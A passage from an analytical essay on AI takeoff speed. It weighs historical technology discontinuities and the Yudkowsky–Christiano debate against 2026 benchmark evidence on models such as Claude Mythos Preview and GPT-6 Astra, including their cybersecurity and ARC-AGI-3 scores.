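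A further problem is that a hundred years of progress is a much smaller improvement in a slow field than in a fast one. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight, which is another 11 doublings. In a field that doubled every year, the same leap would equal only 11 years of progress. Jumps of a hundred years may therefore be almost impossible on fast-moving measures of AI, while a jump of five years could be very important. AI Impacts recorded no jumps smaller than ten years, so its study gives no base rate for five-year jumps.

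### Fifty technologies from a list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid favoring trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. For *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mainly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had plausibly had a discontinuity and, if so, how large the discontinuity was.

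| Was there a discontinuity? | Technologies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19 | Aviation, radar, aluminium, candle making |
| Maybe | 13 | The transistor, the steam engine, batteries |
| Probably not | 18 | Photography, the telephone, hearing aids |

Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24 percent of the list, were "big". Eleven of these were in the first group, and the twelfth was the transistor. Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass a test as strict as the one for large, robust jumps. That would leave four of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to 10 percent. A researcher on the study of 38 trends replied that the two projects shared eight technologies, and that the earlier one had found jumps in three of them, all large and robust. This fits the guess reasonably well, though eight is a small sample.

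The individual judgements are open to dispute. Commenters pointed out that the type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than the older type, and that computing per dollar grew at nearly the same rate after its invention as before. Sempere also counted Gutenberg's printing press as a big discontinuity, and suggested that it was an early hardware overhang in which European printers applied Chinese methods to a much simpler alphabet. Another commenter replied that European and Chinese printers had almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's way of casting type had no Chinese precedent. AI Impacts found no robust jump from the press, but the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43.

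Some people doubt that such classifications are useful. A commenter on Sempere's post argued that with enough hindsight and variables, a researcher can make almost anything look continuous, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. In a similar exchange in *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant thought people wrongly attributed the suddenness of nuclear weapons entirely to the physics of the explosion, when the work also included scaling up uranium and plutonium production. Another objected to picking the metric and the period to fit a narrative. These objections are strongest when a researcher chooses the metric after the event, and matter less when the metric is named in advance.

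### How Yudkowsky and Christiano read the record

Sempere posted his list beneath the transcript of a 2021 discussion in which Yudkowsky, Christiano and others argued about what history implies for AI. Christiano expects AI to keep improving gradually on the measures people care about, much as it has so far and as most technologies do. He thinks the Wright brothers could surprise the world because hardly anyone was working on flight and the first aeroplanes were worth very little. Small ideas rarely have a large effect in a big industry, where many people have already searched for them, so he predicted that AI progress would become less jumpy as the field grew.

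Yudkowsky agrees that inventions have predecessors but argues that they are not nearly as good. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the speed of the successful one. He expects that after any fast takeoff, people will be able to find a smooth-looking history in hindsight. He groups AI with natural selection and human intelligence rather than ships and bridges, and gives little weight to base rates from technology.

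Nate Soares of MIRI suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about where AI is in its history. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks AI has not yet had its equivalent of the first flight. Christiano thinks this happened in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program, and that developers are now doing the kind of slow work that led from the first aeroplanes to commercial airlines.

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger argued that if aliens had told someone in 1800 that new physics would make it possible to destroy cities, the history of boats and buildings would have been almost no help in estimating the power of the bomb. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that new physics would be a reason to abandon the usual rate of sudden jumps, but saw nothing comparable in AI. He thought 24 percent was a reasonable probability for a big jump at some point in a technology's history.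 He gave a far lower probability for a jump in AI near human level, partly because a jump is less likely at one particular point than at any point. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worried that if he gave the sudden arrival of powerful AI more than a 5 percent chance because nothing in physics ruled it out, he would have to give the same odds to countless start-ups with plausible plans to transform their industries.

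Karnofsky's objection is a good reason to start from the base rate, even for someone who finds Yudkowsky's examples persuasive. But more historical cases are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases resemble AI. Christiano's prediction about a growing field is easier to test because it concerns AI itself.

Sudden spending, as in the Manhattan Project, could also cause a jump. A commenter on Sempere's post estimated that an American project on the same scale would cost about $1 trillion, at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending 10,000 times as much would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computing used in AI was growing so quickly.

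### Technologies held back while their inputs improved

None of these counts directly tests for a hardware overhang, in which an input such as computing power keeps improving while something else prevents people from using it. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in other technologies, and his short answer in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* was that there are none.

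Heninger searched several hundred graphs, from the study of 38 trends and from a database of the costs and production of 135 technologies. He looked for steady progress, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, because he was interested in what would happen if governments paused AI.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It didn't quite return to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s before progress paused again. Few people were trying to break the record, and the most expensive cars cost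 only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

Optical cables followed the expected curve more closely. One generation arrived late because it needed three technical changes at once, and progress then caught up with the trend. Heninger reasonably excluded this case from a study of bans. But Sandberg originally worried about software that arrives late because it is hard to write, and a technical delay is a better comparison for that. The negative answer therefore applies mainly to pauses imposed on AI, and much less to late software.

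Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and allowed them again under strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a pause. The money might come back quickly afterwards, but replacing the workers would take longer.

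He also cites nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would make reactors ten times cheaper, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that the old trend would imply by now. One reply is that reactors are a poor comparison, because concrete, steel and years of construction have not become a million times cheaper, even though engineers can now test designs on vastly faster computers. Computing power is one of the main costs of developing AI, and it would probably keep getting cheaper during a pause because chip makers have other customers. How much cheaper depends on AI's share of the chip market. The wait for a jet-powered car did not slow the development of jet engines because racing cars made up almost none of the demand, but AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced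 chips.

A commenter proposed the limits that naval powers placed on warships between the world wars as a possible example. Aircraft kept improving during those years, and the American aircraft carrier fleet then grew about eightfold by 1945. But a naval history specialist replied that the United States would have built many ships in a war with Japan even without the limits. Heninger looked for figures on navy size and found none accurate to within a factor of two.

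The search is less conclusive than the number of graphs suggests. Very few technologies have had a pause imposed from outside while their main input improved quickly, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. Heninger's results show that overhangs have been rare, but they are only weak evidence about how often one would follow such a pause. He still considers a hardware overhang plausible for AI, but not the most likely result of a pause.

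### Before and after HLMI

The historical record is most relevant to a jump that takes AI to HLMI, because people will probably still be directing most of the research, as they did for explosives and superconductors. A forecaster could start with 14 percent, then reduce it because the study's researchers chose promising trends and because HLMI is a broad measure of useful work. An estimate of 5 to 10 percent seems reasonable for a jump as conspicuous as the ten in the study, and smaller jumps are probably more likely. Good evidence of a threshold like the range of early aircraft would be a reason to raise the estimate.

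After HLMI, AI could do the research itself, which no technology in either survey did. Sempere acknowledged that his odds might apply only while humans are the researchers. If AI made research ten times as fast, developers might produce ten times as many new systems a year. Even if each system's chance of being a jump stayed at 1.4 percent, jumps would come ten times as often. Ordinary improvements would also bring as much progress each year as they previously did in ten.

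Christiano's reason for expecting gradual progress might also become weaker. It depends on many competing groups, each releasing something slightly better than the last. A company with millions of AI researchers could make a hundred small improvements in private and release only the final system, which would look like a jump to everyone else. But that many researchers might also try more designs, leaving fewer gaps between one system and the next. Nobody can tell from the historical cases which effect would be larger, because humans did the research in all of them.

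## Jumps measured in AI systems

AI has a much shorter history than ships or explosives, but its developers can test for jumps in a way shipbuilders could not. They can train one design at many sizes and give every version the same test to see whether ability rises gradually or all at once.

### One design at many sizes

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) got almost every problem wrong, but accuracy rose steeply in versions trained with about 2 × 10²² operations or more. Extrapolating from the smaller versions would not have predicted this rise.

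Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. A sum counted as right only if every digit was right. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3 improved smoothly with size. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities listed in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and his co-authors also made image-recognition programs seem to jump by choosing a similarly strict score.

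This effect can be large. For example, if a task has 50 independent steps that must all go right, the chance of completing it is the accuracy on one step raised to the fiftieth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 13.0% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step rises by a tenth, while success on the whole task rises more than a hundredfold. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. A model with 90 percent accuracy per step would fail all of 100 such tasks about 60 percent of the time, and researchers would then record that it had no ability.

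A model may still suddenly become useful for whole tasks, but a developer who measures its performance on individual steps can forecast roughly when that will happen.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level. Performance then rose, even under scores that give partial credit.

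*Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. The researchers trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some artificial tasks, a copy usually either learned the skill or did not, and the share that learned it rose smoothly with model size. A company that can afford only one large training run would see the skill appear suddenly, even though the odds of learning it had risen gradually.

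Single skills can therefore jump for reasons other than scoring, but most of these jumps seem to average out in broad measures. Mertens and colleagues found that AI improved steadily across thousands of work tasks, which fits this pattern.

Takeoff depends on how quickly skills arrive, so increases in the size of training runs also have to be converted into time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, developers need about 17 months to increase them tenfold. A skill that emerges within that range would arrive over one or two generations of models, which is sudden by the standards of most industries but would still take months.

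### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether capability growth had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

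Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It took the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling gives a straight line and only a shrinking doubling time counts as acceleration. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated. It chose the curve with the smallest average error. This test is stricter than comparing how well the curves fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data and still predict badly.

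Progress on three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

Over a few years, the faster rate matters more than the initial gain. Suppose the old line rises by 6 points a year, and the new one starts 3 points higher and rises by 15 points a year. The initial gain is worth six months of progress at the old rate. After a year, the faster rate has added another 9 points, worth eighteen months.

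Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether progress moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up. The data also can't isolate the cause, because companies began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning after the main training run at around the same time. Both changes are closely tied to reasoning models.

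The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

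### Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI published its test nine days after Anthropic announced a model that seemed to break the trend again. The *System Card* (2026) for that model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported "a striking leap" in many scores over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, mainly because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected partners for cyber defence.

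Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from this version are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fitted one straight line through its best models up to a chosen break point and another from there to Mythos Preview, then divided the second slope by the first.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on the break point. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, and a slope over such a short period is very sensitive to announcement dates. A gain of 8 points in two months is a rate of 48 points a year, but if Anthropic had announced the model a month later,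 the rate would have been 32.

Distance above the old trend is a steadier measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model from the same month as Mythos Preview, puts the trend through Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. That gap equals 0.43 years of progress (5.8 / 13.6), or just over five months. AI Impacts only records historical jumps of at least ten years of progress, more than twenty times as much.

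Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 provides a rough check on the gap. It used a smaller set of 11 evaluations, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. The 4.2-point difference is close to the gap of about 4.5 implied by the figures in the Opus 4.7 card.

Anthropic has few tests hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score on Anthropic's index is uncertain, and a different reasonable choice of tests could raise or lower it. METR's time horizon has the same problem. The writer Benjamin Todd compared the two measures in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and expected Mythos Preview to succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 40 hours, but METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

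After the leap, scores rose at almost exactly the old rate. If the leap had started a feedback loop, the next model should have been even further above the old trend. Anthropic announced that model in June 2026, releasing one version, Claude Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards and another, Claude Mythos 5, only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two gives Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks is a rate of about 14 points a year.

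Anthropic concluded that progress was still following the old trend, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump. The margins of error for the two models overlap widely, so this is weak evidence about the exact slope. However, continued growth at 67 points a year would have put Mythos 5 at about 170, above the top of its range (165.4). Later reports give no sign of runaway growth either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model's ability to speed up the company's AI research as "in line with current trends".

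### Smaller estimates from public data

Anthropic's index compares Mythos Preview only with earlier Anthropic models, so a company that has fallen behind can seem to leap when it catches up. In May 2026, *How good is Mythos?* used public benchmark results to compare it with models from every developer. Applying Epoch AI's published method to the benchmarks available for Mythos Preview gave an estimated ECI of 160.4, one month ahead of the trend (with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead). Replacing one flawed programming test with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead (with a range from 0.3 to 4.5 months ahead).

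The table compares these estimates with a line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises by 14.5 points a year. That rate is midway between two that Epoch AI has published for the frontier since 2024. The GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra scores are also from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | ECI | Line | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.2 | 157.2 | −1.7 |
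| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 160.4 to 161.5 (estimate) | 159.7 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 165.6 | 1.2 |

A line through a single model is a crude trend, and all the differences would shift if GPT-5 was unusual. But the table suggests that Anthropic went from about two months behind the industry to about one month ahead, so about half of its five-month leap may have been catching up. Some of the rest may reflect Anthropic's choice of tests. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics counts for more at the top of the public ECI. He would give Anthropic's index more weight, because programming matters more to whether AI can speed up AI research.

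Results on individual benchmarks can also mislead. The largest apparent jump was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 percent ten months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had found in February that at least 82 of the 500 problems were defective, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. Even if Mythos Preview solved the other 418, it must also have passed at least 51 of the defective ones. The most obvious explanation is that the model had seen some of the answers during training, although Anthropic says memorisation was not the main reason for its improvement.

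### Why it was above the trend

Todd, writing before Mythos 5 appeared, suggested four explanations. Mythos Preview might be a fluke or a case of catching up. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't keep repeating. AI might have learned general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, which would keep accelerating progress on those tasks. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He found the first two most plausible.

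The last two predict further acceleration, so the results for Mythos 5 count against them. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances and attributes the gains it can identify to human research, though it considers the details too sensitive to publish. Some staff at first credited Mythos Preview itself with major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

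The main cause may well be the model's size. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Todd infers that it may be about five times as large. By the rough conversion that Cunningham and colleagues used, 15 percent more effective compute adds one ECI point, so a lead of 5.8 points requires only about 2.3 times as much effective compute as the trend would predict. A model five times as large, trained on the same amount of text, would use about five times as much compute. But Anthropic's points are not exactly ECI points, and the high price may also reflect a shortage of chips.

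A larger model would also explain why Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed near the old trend line. They were presumably smaller, and learning to build a bigger model did not by itself improve the smaller ones. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its size, and adds that Anthropic probably took longer than usual to evaluate it. If size is the explanation, Anthropic made these gains a few months earlier than it otherwise would have, and repeating the jump would require another unusually large increase in spending.

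### A larger jump in hacking

The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack, called an exploit. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within a few weeks of Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead.

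A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead in cybersecurity and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's later estimate arose because some of the early results were for an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests. Epoch AI could use results for the version that Anthropic's partners received and newer tests hard enough to separate the models. For example, according to the May estimate, no model had completed the harder of two simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute, but Epoch AI reports that the later version completed it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI's estimate therefore deserves more weight, at least for writing exploits.

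Strict scoring also makes some of these differences look larger. Anthropic compared three of its models with their safeguards switched off:

| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses reproduced at the first attempt | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Exploit capabilities achieved, out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Firefox test: at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
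| Firefox test: complete working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The last two rows use the same attempts. Mythos Preview did eight times as well as Opus 4.8 when only complete exploits count, but only about a quarter better when partial successes count too. Scoring can't explain the whole difference between the models, because Mythos Preview also scored 80 percent more than Opus 4.8 on the 16-point test, which gives partial credit.

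Results were similar on the easier of the UK institute's two networks, where an attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt, so the advance looks more abrupt when measured by completed attacks than by steps reached.

However, the complete exploits matter most to a defender, because one working attack could ruin a company that might tolerate many half-finished ones.

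The evidence is less clear for finding weaknesses than for exploiting them. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious weaknesses reported across 21 major organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The rise could reflect a jump in ability, but many more people were also searching with AI, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, found only one minor weakness with Mythos Preview, having already checked the code with other AI tools. Results can rise suddenly because spending did, even if older models could have found many of the same weaknesses.

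### ARC-AGI-3

The steepest rise in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. It places AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the environments. The best early score was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures the foundation revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

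Measured in percentage points, progress sped up. Scores rose about 30 points in the first four months and 32.5 in the next six weeks. But the test was new and its scores started near zero, so there was no established trend to compare these gains with.

Odds of success give a more useful comparison, if the score is treated as the share of tasks a system solves. A score of 0.5 percent means odds of 1 to 199. By late July the odds were about 86 times as high, and over the next six weeks they almost quadrupled. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods, so progress on this scale was very fast but fairly steady.

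Epoch AI builds the ECI on a similar idea. It assumes that as a model's ability rises, its score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Models can therefore go from failing almost all of a test to passing most of it while overall ability rises steadily. At its usual rate, the ECI frontier would have risen by about seven points in the same six months. If general ability alone drove the ARC-AGI-3 scores, each of those points must have multiplied the odds of success by about 2.3. That is possible if the environments are all about equally hard for AI, but training aimed at similar puzzles may also have helped.

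General ability may not have been the only cause of Opus 5's record on ARC-AGI-3. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software, which treats every company's models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. A record that combined the two scores in one series would show a 37-point jump in a day, even though the model had not changed.

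### How far one developer gets ahead

None of these results put one project ahead of all the others combined, as Rice's definition of a discontinuity requires. The lead on ARC-AGI-3 has also moved between companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent in the ARC Prize Foundation's first figures. A revision in April put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first, Anthropic improved the record in July, and OpenAI beat it in September.

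Rankings on the ECI have changed in a similar way. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 passed that score within six months. The estimates for Mythos Preview are higher still, but GPT-6 Astra exceeded them five months later. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

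Rivals matched parts of Mythos Preview's performance even faster. *How good is Mythos?*, published four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, included results for GPT-5.5, which scored 82.7 percent on a broad test of computer tasks, against 82 percent for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5.5 was still well behind at writing exploits, so Anthropic's lead lasted longer in that important skill than in general ability.

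Open models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly an advance might spread beyond the leading companies. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models on the ECI by about three months on average. The gap in September 2026 is harder to express in months, but Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, nearly 12 points below Opus 5.5. The gap was less than 7 points when the best closed model scored 53, so it can change substantially in a few weeks.

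The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the software weaknesses Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a weakness that someone points out is easier than finding it in a large program, and much easier than writing an exploit for it.

### Gradual development and sudden release

All these comparisons depend on when companies choose to reveal their models. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and the public could not use it even then. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic released the weaker Opus 4.7 instead on 16 April. Someone who followed only public releases would have seen the old trend continue.

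Dating a model a month later takes a month off its lead, so the choice of date affects the size of the jump. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the usual trend dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. The first publicly available model at least as capable overall was Fable 5, released two months after that announcement. Dated from Fable 5's release, Mythos Preview's five-month lead in Anthropic's index would have been about three months. Dating every model from its first internal use would be fairer, but companies rarely publish those dates.

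Public users then got the improvement all at once. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which scored 155.5 on its index, on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which scored 161.3. The best publicly available model therefore improved by almost six points in twelve days, compared with less than half a point on the old trend. This comparison is approximate because the scores come from slightly different versions of the index and Fable 5's safeguards make it fall back on Opus 4.8 in some sensitive fields. Inside Anthropic, the same improvement had taken at least fifteen weeks, from the first early version of Mythos Preview through the stronger one in April to Mythos 5 in June.
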